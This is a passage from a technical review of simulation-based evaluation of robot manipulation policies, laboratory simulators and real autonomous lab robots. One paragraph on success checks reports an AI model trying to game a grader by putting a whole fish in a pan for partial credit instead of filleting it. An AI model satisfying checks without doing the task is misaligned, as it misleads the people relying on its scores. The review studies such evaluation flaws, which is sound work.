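*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMRV along with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. The team wanted scenes just realistic enough to rank policies trained on real data. To match the robot's motion, they fitted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to recorded movements. To match its camera images, they placed the simulated objects in front of a photograph of the real background and covered them with textures from real photographs. Across about 1,500 episodes, simulated and real scores correlated strongly. Li and colleagues still present SIMPLER as a guide for improving policies and do not expect it to replace physical tests.

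A developer could use DREAM, the system that rebuilds a workspace from video, to choose between policies, but would usually underestimate how often the chosen policy works. Sato and colleagues trained three types of policy on real demonstrations of two tasks, then ran them in the reconstruction and on the robot. The correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99, and MMRV was zero on both tasks. But simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in five of the six comparisons, and equal in the sixth.

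### Precision tasks and hidden retries

The robotics company X Square Robot tested a single policy on eight tasks for its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). It correlated simulated and real scores across tasks, so the result shows whether the simulator can separate easy tasks from hard ones, but not whether it can rank policies. For five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation (r) was 0.96. Adding three precision tasks, including sliding a ring onto a rod, lowered it to 0.74. When the score gave partial credit for completed steps, the correlation fell less, from 0.99 to 0.84.

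The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and never in simulation. The company had already tuned the simulated arms to follow real paths to within millimetres, so matching the arm's motion was not enough to make the two scores agree. In simulation, the policy often failed to place the glasses at first, and their legs could then fold. The policy had not seen folded glasses in training and could not recover.

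Similar success rates in simulation and reality can hide different behaviour. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, but one simulated run took ten tries, and most of the others also took more than one. Laboratories therefore need to compare first-try success separately.

### What makes a simulator a better predictor

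Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, measured how much appearance and physics each contribute to predicting real performance. Their simulator draws the scene with Gaussian splatting, the coloured-blob method that DREAM also uses. It represents soft objects as masses joined by springs, with stiffnesses fitted to a video of a person handling the object. The team tested four types of policy, trained only on real data, at several stages of training. They then repeated the tests without either the colour matching between the simulated and real cameras or the fitted physics. The table shows how well simulated success rates correlated with real ones.

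| Simulator | Packing a soft toy | Threading a rope through a clip | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without colour matching | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Isaac Lab | – | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Accurate physics mattered most for the toy, whose limbs have to bend to fit in a box. For the rigid block, wrong friction hardly changed the correlation between simulated and real scores, while wrong colours made the policies misjudge the block's position and push it differently. A wrong friction coefficient may barely change the policies' ranking if it affects them all similarly. Isaac Lab could not simulate the toy stably, and it modelled the rope as a chain of rigid links. The study shows that simulated tests can be informative even for soft objects, but someone has to fit the model to each object first.

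Researchers can also adapt the policy to the simulation's appearance. *PolaRiS*, another system that builds test scenes from real ones, improves its correlation by briefly training each policy on simulated data before the test. Ranawaka and colleagues found that without this training, its average correlation was more than 0.59 below the 0.91 of their own system, SimFoundry. They also raised SimFoundry's correlation from 0.90 to 0.95 by scoring each step of a task separately. Otherwise, one difficult step can hide differences between policies on all the others.

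*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) examines this kind of adaptation more closely, testing five vision-language-action models on nine tabletop tasks with a real arm and in three simulators. Scores from the REALM simulator predicted the real ones best, with an average r of 0.79. After the policies were lightly trained on REALM data, the correlation rose to 0.88 and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. Too much training, according to the study, makes policies repeat fixed movements and hides how well they generalize. A laboratory would need some real scores to know when to stop training.

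### Finding the conditions that cause failure

The *Practical Recipe* study also tested whether simulators reveal the right weaknesses. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout of objects, the wording of instructions, or the objects themselves. For each policy, they calculated how harmful each change d was:

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

where S_d is the success rate under that change, and S_max and S_min are the policy's highest and lowest success rates across the changes. The least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1, however good the policy is overall. The table shows averages over the five policies.

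| Setting | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

REALM ranked the policies' weaknesses in the same order as the real tests did. VLA-Arena would have led a developer to work on object layout, although unfamiliar objects reduced performance more on the real robot. When the wording changed, VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in exactly the same order as the real tests, but when the appearance changed, its ranking was unrelated to the real one. A single validation figure therefore cannot show that a simulator is reliable under all conditions.

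SIMPLER's average correlation in this study was only 0.40, much weaker than its original results suggested. The new study used different policies and tasks, and its real arm was a different type from the two that SIMPLER was built to simulate, so the low figure doesn't refute the earlier results. But it shows that a simulator that predicts real scores well for some robots may not do so for a new one.

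### Does training in simulation inflate the score?

One hypothesis is that whether a simulator overestimates or underestimates a policy's real performance depends on where the policy was trained. A policy trained in simulation can learn to exploit the simulator's faults, for example by pushing a tube through a rack wall that is too soft, and its simulated score will then be too high. A policy trained on real data may score too low in simulation because the simulator's colours and contacts differ from those in its training data.

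There is fairly strong evidence that policies do worse on physical robots than in simulation. Hickok's bin-task policy, OpenAI's block-turning hand and the *FabricBench* policies all did. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on navigation in which policies trained in simulation may have exploited its imperfections. But a score can fall without any exploitation, because the real robot's images and physics differ from those the policy trained on.

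The multi-task experiment by Ranawaka and colleagues is a more direct test because it includes the same policy, π0.5-DROID, before and after simulated training. This policy had already learned from real robots. The team also trained the general version of π0.5 on the same simulated tasks.

| Policy | 13 tasks in the simulated training: simulated / real | Bias | Seven other tasks: simulated / real | Bias |
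|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5-DROID | 30% / 28% | +2 | 37% / 26% | +11 |
| π0.5-DROID after simulated training | 61% / 46% | +15 | 33% / 26% | +7 |
| π0.5 after simulated training | 51% / 45% | +6 | 45% / 29% | +16 |

Simulated training raised π0.5-DROID's bias from 2 to 15 points on the tasks it practised, as the hypothesis predicts. The simulated score therefore exaggerated how much the training helped on the real robot for those tasks. On the other tasks the bias fell slightly, so the inflation seems specific to the practised tasks.

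The evidence for the second half of the hypothesis is weaker. The DREAM and X2Real results fit it, since those policies learned from real data and mostly did worse in simulation. But simulation slightly overestimated π0.5-DROID's performance even before the policy was trained on simulated data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) provides another counterexample. Instead of a physics engine, its simulator uses a neural network trained on about 600 real recordings per task to predict the next camera image from recent images and the robot's actions. In three of four tasks, policies trained on real data scored slightly higher in this simulator than on the robot. The simulator's images resemble the policies' training data, so they should confuse the policies less, and the network may also predict success too readily when a grasp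 is marginal.

A policy's training therefore gives a reasonable first guess about the direction of error, especially when the policy was trained on the same task in simulation. A developer can't use it to work out how many points to add or subtract. The 70% and 0% for the glasses show how wrong a fixed correction could be.

Choosing the best of several policies by simulated score can also inflate that score, wherever the policies were trained. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a policy in 20 simulated runs each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%. The best score will average about 77% by luck alone. This kind of selection also favours versions that happen to suit the simulator's faults. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a policy's real performance by optimising its simulated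 score. Its simulated tests use many varied scenes for each task, so that a policy can't do well by suiting just one.

### Small samples and convenient tasks

Many of the reported correlations are based on few policies and few physical trials. With only three policies, unrelated, normally distributed scores would correlate at r = 0.80 or higher about 21% of the time, and at 0.98 or higher about 6% of the time. Sato and colleagues ran 15 trials per policy and task, so a gap of 7 to 14 points amounts to one or two trials. If a policy succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 52 to 96%. The consistent direction of the gap is better evidence of bias than its size.

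The real ranking may also be wrong. The *Practical Recipe* study included only five real attempts for each combination of policy, task and change, so each policy's score under a given change came from 45 attempts across the nine tasks. Near 50% success, the standard error of such a score is about 7 points, more than twice REALM's average MMRV of 3 points. Some of REALM's ranking mistakes could therefore be noise in the physical tests. More trials make the comparison more reliable. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a learned simulator whose scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.99 with a real-world leaderboard, and the correlation rose as the team ran more trials in more varied scenes.

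Pooling tasks can make a simulator look better at ranking policies than it is. Suppose that on an easy task, policies A and B score 0.9 and 0.8 in reality but 0.8 and 0.9 in simulation. On a hard task, they score 0.2 and 0.1 in reality but 0.1 and 0.2 in simulation. The simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order on both tasks, yet r across the four pairs of scores is 0.96, because both policies score much higher on the easy task in both settings. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports an r of 0.91 from scores pooled over three tasks, so part of that correlation may come from differences in task difficulty. *H2RBench* (2026) also calculates r from 16 pooled pairs of method and task, but adds MMRV to check the rankings within each task.

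The choice of tasks also matters. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the four SIMPLER scenes based on the Bridge dataset with 70 scenes they built automatically from the same dataset. All the policies scored much higher on the four SIMPLER scenes. Jangir and colleagues conclude that a few selected scenes can overstate ability, although faults in the automatic reconstruction could also have made the 70 scenes harder. Their physical check covered one task and three policies, too few to settle which set is closer to reality.

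It often makes sense to leave out tasks that every policy fails, because policies with identical scores can't be ranked. Ranawaka and colleagues gave their less capable policies easier tasks for this reason. But the resulting correlation applies to tasks of moderate difficulty. X2Real's eight comparison tasks mainly involve rigid objects, and its correlation dropped when precision mattered. A laboratory can't assume that either correlation holds for seating a pipette tip or pouring a reagent.

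### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A developer can estimate a simulator's bias and correct for it by running some trials in both settings from the same starting layouts. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops this approach under the name SureSim and provides statistical guarantees for the result. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

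Ĵ_real = (average of N simulated runs) + (average of real − simulated over n paired runs)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated runs. On 20 layouts tested both ways, it succeeds 15 times on the robot and 11 times in simulation. The robot's success rate is 20 percentage points higher, so the corrected estimate is 80%. The real trials alone would give 75%, but the policy's 55% success rate on those layouts in simulation suggests that they were slightly harder than average.

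This correction makes the estimate more precise only if the simulator predicts individual trials well. Let ρ be the correlation between real and simulated outcomes on the same layout. If both outcomes have variance σ² and simulated runs are plentiful, the variance of the corrected estimate is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, compared with σ²/n for the real trials alone. The correction therefore helps only when ρ is above 0.5. Below that, averaging the real trials alone gives a better estimate. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still have a ρ below 0.5, because a policy can fail equally often in simulation and reality but on different layouts.

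## What simulated laboratories can and cannot show

Simulated laboratories are programs with virtual benches, instruments and vessels, where developers train and score robot policies. The meaning of a score depends on which events the program computes, which it only draws, and what it counts as success. Correcting a simulated score requires paired trials on a physical robot, and most simulated laboratories have none.

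### What the simulators compute

When a robot pours one reagent into another, a simulator can compute the flow and the reaction, apply a fixed rule when the liquids touch, or just change the colour on the screen. All three may look the same on camera.

*Chemistry3D* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) simulates liquids as particles. When reactants touch, the program looks up the reaction in a database built from 65 basic inorganic reactions, then calculates the products, colour, temperature and pH. The pH calculation ignores the ionization of weak acids and bases, so it gives 0.1 mol/L acetic acid a pH of 7, when the real value is about 2.9. A simulated experiment that depends on a weak acid would therefore give the wrong reading even if the robot handled the glassware perfectly.

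*LabUtopia* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to infer what happens when any of 200 listed substances mix. The simulator then changes the liquid's appearance or adds a product to match. An AI system that experiments in this laboratory can therefore only discover reaction outcomes that GPT-4o mini predicts.

*MATTERIX* computes heat flow and reaction speed from equations, with constants that a chemist supplies. It models many instruments with fixed rules instead. For example, once the simulated pipette enters a tip, the tip attaches and moves with it, so the simulation cannot show a badly seated tip leaking.

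Some platforms add physics that general engines lack. *AutoBio* (Lan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds modules for common laboratory mechanisms and reports that vision-language-action models had trouble with precise manipulation, visual reasoning and following instructions. According to *Labimus* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), those modules cover screw threads and quasistatic liquids, which the program treats as always settled. *Labimus* itself simulates weighing powder, and represents each grain as a small rigid body because Isaac Sim's built-in particle system flowed too easily to form heaps. Its simulated balance adds up the masses of the grains on the pan, so it does not reproduce the effect of draughts, which disturb the reading of a real balance and are the reason it has doors.

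The most detailed chemistry is in the titration task of *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, a project in which coding agents write the simulators. In a titration, a chemist adds one solution to another drop by drop until an indicator changes colour, then calculates the unknown concentration from the volume added. The simulation divides the liquid into 348,160 particles and tracks the amounts of five chemical species in each. Pink appears where a drop lands and fades as the robot swirls the flask. The agents also ran eight physics checks, including whether the closed valve leaks and whether the total volume stays constant.

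*DexBioLab* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds flames, vapour and bubbles to a simulated biology laboratory as moving coloured particles that do not affect the physics. The flame changes colour when the robot turns the burner's rings, but it cannot heat anything. The vapour still tests whether a policy can work when part of its view is blocked.

### What counts as success

*LabUtopia*'s general rule is that the scene must stay close to its goal state for two seconds after the robot finishes. The comparison in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* describes its pouring check as a tilt angle past a threshold. If tilt is the only condition, a robot that empties the beaker onto the bench would pass.

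*Pipette* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores 12 biomedical tasks by position and angle. In one, the robot has to bring a pipette to a petri dish, and it succeeds if the horizontal distance is at most 12 cm and the pipette stays high enough. A common petri dish is about 9 cm wide, so the robot can succeed with the pipette entirely beside the dish. SmolVLA's 90% on this task therefore measures how often it carries the pipette to roughly the right place.

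The same checks also affect training. *Pipette* replays 30 human demonstrations per task with changes in lighting, camera position, speed and movement, and keeps the replays that pass, so a loose check lets imprecise examples into the training data.

| Platform and task | What the robot has to achieve |
|---|---|
| *LabUtopia*, pouring | Tilt the vessel past a set angle |
| *Pipette*, bringing a pipette to a dish | Come within 12 cm and stay high enough |
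| *Pipette*, picking up a test tube | Lift it 2 cm for half a second, tilting it less than 35° |
| *Labimus*, placing a weighing boat | Reach the pan, and for the stricter score, land within 15 mm of its centre |
| *Labimus*, weighing powder | Deposit 0.850 g, to within 0.001 g |
| *Gym-Anything*, titration | Stop within one drop of the endpoint, with pink lasting 30 seconds and under 0.05 mL spilled or lost |

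The stricter checks come closer to what a chemist needs, but few policies can meet them. In *Labimus*, the policy ACT got the weighing boat onto the pan in eight of 150 attempts, and five of those were within 15 mm of the centre. The three policies tested opened the balance door in 47 to 57% of attempts, but none pressed the tare button in more than 2%. Wu, Jin and colleagues have not yet published scores for weighing the powder.

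A detailed check can still be wrong. Auditing agents in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* found that the check for a football task rejected goals just inside the post, and that the check for a barcode task gave an untouched shelf more credit than a partly scanned one. The builders corrected such faults before testing. AI systems may also try to satisfy the check without doing the task. Claude Opus 5.5, asked to fillet a fish and put the skeleton in a separate pan, put the whole fish there to try to get partial credit. It got none because the check also looked for meat in that pan.

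### DexBioLab: easy lids and difficult tubes

*DexBioLab*, released in October 2026, contains 14 tasks for robot arms with grippers or multi-fingered hands. Wu, Shi and colleagues tested four policies on 12 of them, running each policy 300 times per task. One policy, Fast-WAM, learns to predict future camera images as well as movements. The table shows success rates in per cent, except for the mixer panel, where scores include partial credit.

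| Task | Diffusion policy | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close centrifuge lid | 30.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 43.3 |
| Close thermal cycler lid | 87.0 | 5.3 | 49.7 | 99.7 |
| Ignite Bunsen burner | 60.7 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| Open thermal cycler lid | 14.3 | 56.7 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| Attach pipette tip | 5.0 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 |
| Transfer tube | 2.7 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Heat and stir agar | 1.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
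| Manipulate tweezers | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Operate mixer panel | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Aspirate with pipette | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Load centrifuge | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Tighten tube cap | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On eight of the 12 tasks, no policy scored above 21%. The four easier tasks involve pushing or turning a part that can move in only one way, while most of the others require the robot to hold a small object and align it. The physical robot in *BioProVLA-Agent* was likewise far better at closing a centrifuge lid than at tightening a tube cap.

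Results also depend heavily on the policy. π0.5 closed the thermal cycler's lid in 5% of runs, while Fast-WAM closed it in nearly all of them. Fast-WAM's 43% success rate on the centrifuge lid has a standard error of 30 points across three random seeds, so the rate must have varied greatly between seeds.

For their physical test, Wu, Shi and colleagues used simulated examples to help train a robot to move a tube between racks. They compared two training sets, each combining ten real demonstrations with 90 simulated ones. The simulated images had backgrounds reconstructed from scans of a real scene in one set and the simulator's plain background in the other. The robot made 20 attempts after each kind of training. Each attempt scored 3 points out of 10 if the robot grasped the tube, 5 if it picked it up, 8 if it started to insert it and 10 if it inserted it fully. The average score was 66%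 of the maximum with realistic backgrounds and 17% with plain ones, so at least nine of the 20 attempts after plain-background training ended without a grasp.

This is good evidence that realistic backgrounds help when real demonstrations are scarce, although the paper's appendix describes the training data differently, as 100 real demonstrations. It is not evidence that the scores in the table predict physical success, because the tube task is not one of the 12 and the paper does not compare simulated and real scores for the same policy. The 66% is also a progress score, so a robot could reach it without fully inserting any tube.

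### Physical checks on the other platforms

*MATTERIX* has the most direct physical validation. Its developers programmed a robot in simulation, then tested the program on a real one. The real robot picked up a beaker and placed it on a hotplate in 9 of 12 attempts, and poured water successfully in 9 of 10. It poured an average of 59.6 mL from a beaker holding about 102 mL, compared with 61.3 mL from 100 mL in simulation. The averages are close, but the real amounts varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.9 mL compared with 4.4 mL in simulation.

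One pour succeeded on the bench but failed in simulation because the simulated table was the wrong size and the beaker fell off it. In a separate test of the chemistry, a reaction that produces iodine ran faster in simulation than in the real beaker, so a robot that relied on the simulated timing would have moved on too early.

*Chemistry3D* compares simulation with reality only for vision. Networks trained on its images could recognize real transparent containers, but the paper gives no success rates for handling them. All the robot scores in *LabUtopia*, *Pipette*, *Labimus* and *Gym-Anything for Robotics* come from simulation, although the last checks some of its physics against real measurements. *LabDex* is unusual in pairing its simulated bench with a physical one.

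### "It completed the protocol in simulation, so it could do so physically"

This argument needs four premises:

1. The simulator models the physics that decides the outcome.
2. The success check matches the scientific result.
3. The system has the same information, controls and time on the real robot.
4. Its mistakes are as easy to repair.

Whether a simulator includes the physics that determines success depends on the step. A rigid-body engine handles a hinged lid well, but a pipette tip has to seal, and a simulated tip that attaches by rule always seals. Simulated grip can also be misleading. *Pipette* uses a very stiff simulated gripper to stop objects from slipping. If its settings are in standard units, each finger would press on a 30 mm tube with about 150 N, while *Gym-Anything for Robotics* limits grippers on the same make of arm to 70 N. A policy could therefore succeed in simulation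 with a grasp that the real gripper cannot produce.

Checks match results least well in experiments whose outcome appears later. A robot can put every vessel in the right place and still contaminate a culture, and the contamination may not show for days. The titration check matches its result much better because it measures the endpoint itself.

The third premise often fails for language models. In *Chemistry3D*'s demonstration, the model receives the positions and labels of the containers directly, so it never has to find clear glass in an image. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* measured how much such access can matter. Across 11 simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a reward of 0.14 out of 1 on its first attempt when it had only camera images and robot feedback, and 0.34 when it could also read the simulator's internal state. The scene also stays still while the model decides, as in Hickok's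 simulator, so slow decisions have no physical consequences. On two tasks with a gift box, Claude took about 29 minutes per task.

Mistakes also often do less harm in simulation. In the football task, Claude's humanoid robot could not stay upright, so Claude had it kick the ball while falling. The goal counted, but a real robot would have hit the ground. The simulator also restores any lost sample before the next attempt.

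If any of the four premises is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the robot might still succeed on the bench, as the soft-bodied lifting robot did despite an unchecked simulation. If all four premises hold, one simulated success shows only that physical success is possible. A claim about reliability requires a success rate over many runs.

### "It failed in simulation, so it could not do it physically"

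Failure in simulation implies failure in reality only if the simulation is no harder than reality and the check accepts every valid result. *MATTERIX*'s undersized table and the rejected football goals show that these conditions are not always met. A task may even be impossible in the simulator. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* showed that each required interaction was achievable, but its demonstrations allowed artificial forces and did not have to complete the whole task. This limits what can be concluded from the main result, that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 failed all 25 test tasks. Claude completed 32% of an easier set of 25, so at least some tasks can be completed in the simulators.

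The argument also assumes that the simulated robot has the sensors and equipment that a real laboratory could provide. *LabUtopia* leaves touch sensors off by default, although touch helps with insertion. More importantly, a laboratory can change the task. The best policy in *DexBioLab* tightened a tube cap in fewer than 1% of runs, but the dedicated capping machine described earlier capped and uncapped vials every time. The simulated failure is evidence about those policies and robot hands, and a laboratory that buys the machine needs neither for that step.

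Finally, the test must bring out the best the system can do, because a failure on the first try, with little training or help, is weak evidence of a lasting limit. SmolVLA never took a petri dish out of an incubator after training on *Pipette*'s original 30 demonstrations, but it succeeded in 92% of attempts after training on the expanded set. Claude also improved with practice and prompting. Its average reward in the 11 simulations rose from 0.14 to 0.22 over three attempts, and a fresh copy reached 0.29 on its first attempt when a coach that could read the simulator's state gave it verbal hints.

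Results on long tasks need especially careful interpretation. In *LabUtopia*'s beaker-cleaning task, ACT completed the first step in 99% of runs and the seventh in under 2%. This is strong evidence that the policy could not run the procedure alone, but much weaker evidence about a system in which a person steps in at the point where most runs fail.

### Using simulated laboratories in safety assessments

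A safety assessor may want to know whether an AI system could carry out dangerous laboratory work for someone who lacks the skills. Overestimating its ability could lead to unnecessary restrictions, and underestimating it could leave a danger without safeguards. How much weight the assessor should give a simulated result depends on whether the simulation is lenient or strict.

Suppose the assessor starts with a 30% belief that a system has some physical ability. The pass rates below are hypothetical.

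| Simulation | Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

A pass in the lenient simulation is only weak evidence of real ability, while a failure is fairly reassuring. In the strict simulation, a pass is alarming, but a failure leaves considerable doubt. Existing simulated laboratories are easier than reality in some ways, because checks are loose and time is paused, and harder in others, because there is no sense of touch and the hands are awkward. An assessor therefore cannot infer the pass rates from a description of the simulator. Physical trials of the decisive steps, with harmless materials, would help to estimate them.

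Assessors also have to ask a question that matches the threat. Passing a simulated test can show that a model chooses sensible steps and keeps track of samples, which may help a person who does the physical handling. Even if a robot can't finish the task alone, the model might still help in this way. To rule that out, an assessor would have to test the model with the people and equipment it is likely to have.

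Other assessments test whether an AI system would cause accidents when it controls a laboratory robot. A simulator can hide these accidents if it leaves out the relevant physics. In one *DexBioLab* task, the robot uses tweezers to put a vial into a flask of liquid nitrogen. The vapour is only a visual effect, so if a policy dipped the robot's fingers into the flask, the cold would not damage them. The run could still count as a success unless someone added a check for this mistake.

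## Robots that have run real experiments

Some laboratory robots have run real experiments for days at a time, even though learned policies still often fail to pick up a test tube. The robots' engineers mostly avoided the transfer problem by arranging one bench so that programmed movements would work on it, rather than training a skill that would work on any bench. A long run may therefore be weak evidence of what the same robot could do elsewhere, unless the team also describes how it achieved the run.

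### What a deployment record should contain

An informative record starts with the number of runs the team attempted, including those that stopped early. Without that number, readers can't tell whether three successful runs came from a robot that always works or one that works a third of the time.

The record should also give the hours the robot worked unattended, because a project's length in calendar days can mislead. The review *AI for Science in Space* (2026) makes this point about a long biological campaign. The same is true of Maholo, the dual-arm robot that Kanda and colleagues used in 2022 to search for a better cell-culture protocol, because cells grow for days between short periods of handling. Supplies also limit unattended hours. Ada, a robot that makes thin films, could process seven samples before someone had to restock it, and a later version with a different process could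 handle about 40 to 60.

The record of a robot experiment should sort human interventions by kind, because a team can schedule the refilling of a bottle but not the freeing of a jammed vial. A reset by remote control counts as an intervention even if nobody enters the room. The record should also give the cause of each failure, because a dropped vial is evidence about manipulation and a software crash is not. It should list changes to the room and equipment, since another laboratory would have to repeat them. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, treat independent replication as a separate level of evidence from a team's own experiments.

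### Eight days in Liverpool

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm on a mobile base that searched for mixtures that use light to release hydrogen from water. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. According to the University of Liverpool's *Autonomous robot*, the robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours and completed 6,500 manipulations.

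The paper's supplement has no count of interventions during those eight days. The storage stations held 39 racks of 16 vials, and 688 experiments fill 43 racks, so someone probably restocked the stations at least once.

The supplement contains an unusually full error log from development in 2019. Over 50 days of operation, the system spent 4.5% of its time in error, or a little over two days. Dispensing liquids and sealing vials accounted for 60% of the error time, the mobile robot for 17%, and the gas chromatograph that measured the hydrogen for 15%. The team then improved the positioning routines and checked more strictly for malformed vials. By July, errors affected about one sample in 200. Burger and colleagues attribute only three errors in about 5,200 samples to the robot itself.

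A run of 6,500 manipulations demands very high reliability from each one. If they succeed independently, the chance of completing all of them is as follows:

| Reliability per manipulation | Chance of 6,500 without a failure |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.15% |
| 99.95% | 4% |
| 99.99% | 52% |
| 99.999% | 94% |

If no manipulation failed during the eight days, the run supports a reliability of at least 99.95% with 95% confidence. If people had to correct three failures, 99.95% would be the best estimate rather than a lower limit.

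The error log gives a better estimate of the robot's reliability. The eight-day run took about 9.4 manipulations per experiment, so 5,200 samples would take about 49,000 manipulations. Three robot errors in that many manipulations is about one in 16,000, or 99.994% reliability. At that rate, the robot would have a 67% chance of running for eight days without an error. The platform as a whole was less reliable. At one error per 200 samples, a run of 688 experiments would average 3.4 errors, and only 3% of such runs would have none. The instruments around the robot therefore limited long runs more than the robot did.

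These estimates include only detected errors. In a separate test of 64 sealed vials, the team found one loose cap because the vial contained far too much oxygen.

### What followed in Liverpool

The same laboratory has since moved to more varied chemistry, but its later published runs are shorter. Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, used two mobile robots to carry samples from a commercial synthesis machine to two analytical instruments. Software decided which reactions to continue by following rules set by chemists. One run lasted three days, and another lasted almost four, during which the researchers report no intervention except restocking.

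During the longer run, one molecule closed into an unintended ring with the same mass as the target. The measurements the software used at that stage could not distinguish the two. A person found the mistake in other data, and it would not have appeared in a count of mechanical failures.

In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) automated paracetamol synthesis in a one-litre reactor, including filtering and weighing the product and cleaning the reactor. The robot completed three syntheses in a row in 20 hours 52 minutes, with yields of about 57%, compared with 59.9% for a chemist who followed the same procedure. Each synthesis took the robot about seven hours and would take a person about three. The researchers calculate that one robot serving five reactors around the clock could produce 12 times as much as a chemist with a single reactor. They write that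 their current system could not do this because it does not detect when it has put something down slightly out of place.

Someone has to reload the powder dispensers about every 14 hours, so the 21-hour run presumably included a reload. Three successes in three attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

### Yeast, electrochemistry and lasers

*RoboCulture* (Angers, Darvish and colleagues, 2025) reports a "fully autonomous" 15-hour yeast culture. The robot photographed the yeast every five minutes, tracked its growth, and divided full wells into fresh ones. But a person had prepared the plate, and the team triggered the dividing steps by hand as a safety precaution. The team also triggered this step early for the slowest group because time was short.

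In a separate test, the robot tried to insert a pipette tip into 576 wells, with the plate in six random positions. It succeeded on the first try in 532 cases and after a retry in 38, and it failed in six. Dividing one group of six wells takes about 42 insertions, so the three yeast groups needed about 126. If each insertion had an independent 99% chance of success, all 126 would succeed only 28% of the time. But all six failures came from three of the plate positions, so the odds are probably much better when the plate is well placed.

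*ORGANA* (2024) describes a chemistry assistant that plans with a language model and completed four long experiments. The assistant ran one of them, an electrochemical measurement, three times and obtained values close to those in the literature. Its developers write that help from users makes it more robust to failures, so a complete record would include how often users helped.

In *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery* (2026), Choi, Vaidya and colleagues at MIT had a robot arm build a working laser from ten parts scattered on a table. They do not state how many complete builds they attempted, but they do give figures for repairs. When someone knocked a lens out of place, the robot restored the laser in all ten trials, taking just under three minutes on average. In four of those trials, putting the lens back once was enough. When the team turned the mirror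 knobs at random, the robot recovered in nine of ten trials.

Industrial suppliers now sell arms for similar bench work. Buntz (2026) reports in *ABB brings GoFa cobots to the lab bench* that the robot maker ABB showed three cells with its GoFa arms at a trade fair in February 2026. The arms' tasks included pipetting, weighing, filtration and handling volumetric flasks. Buntz gives no run counts or failure rates, so the demonstrations are evidence of the range of tasks the arms can do, but not of their reliability. Sadhu and colleagues' comparison with skilled operators is stronger evidence for industrial use, although it covers only cell therapy.

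| System | Reported run | What people still did | Main changes for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues | 8 days, 688 experiments | Restocked supplies; reset some faults remotely during development | Fixed cubes, custom gripper, custom capping and dispensing stations |
| Dai and colleagues | Almost 4 days | Restocked chemicals and consumables | Motorized door on the synthesis machine |
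| Brass and colleagues | 21 hours, 3 syntheses | Prepared the equipment, reloaded powder | Markers, printed handles, motorized fume hood and valve |
| Angers and colleagues | 15 hours, 1 culture | Prepared the plate, triggered the dividing steps | Markers, custom pipette, printed tip rack |
| Choi and colleagues | Laser built from 10 parts | Mounted the parts, supplied the layout | Printed housings, markers, magnetic bases |

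### Arranging the laboratory instead of training the robot

Engineers stored the positions each robot needed and made sure it could find them again, so none of these systems had to learn manipulation in general. The Liverpool robot's laser scanners brought its base to within 10 mm of a station, but placing a vial required precision better than 0.5 mm. The robot therefore touched a cube fixed to the bench at six points, three on the top and three on two of the sides. These points defined three planes, and the corner where they met gave the robot its position to within 0.12 mm. It could then repeat stored movements.

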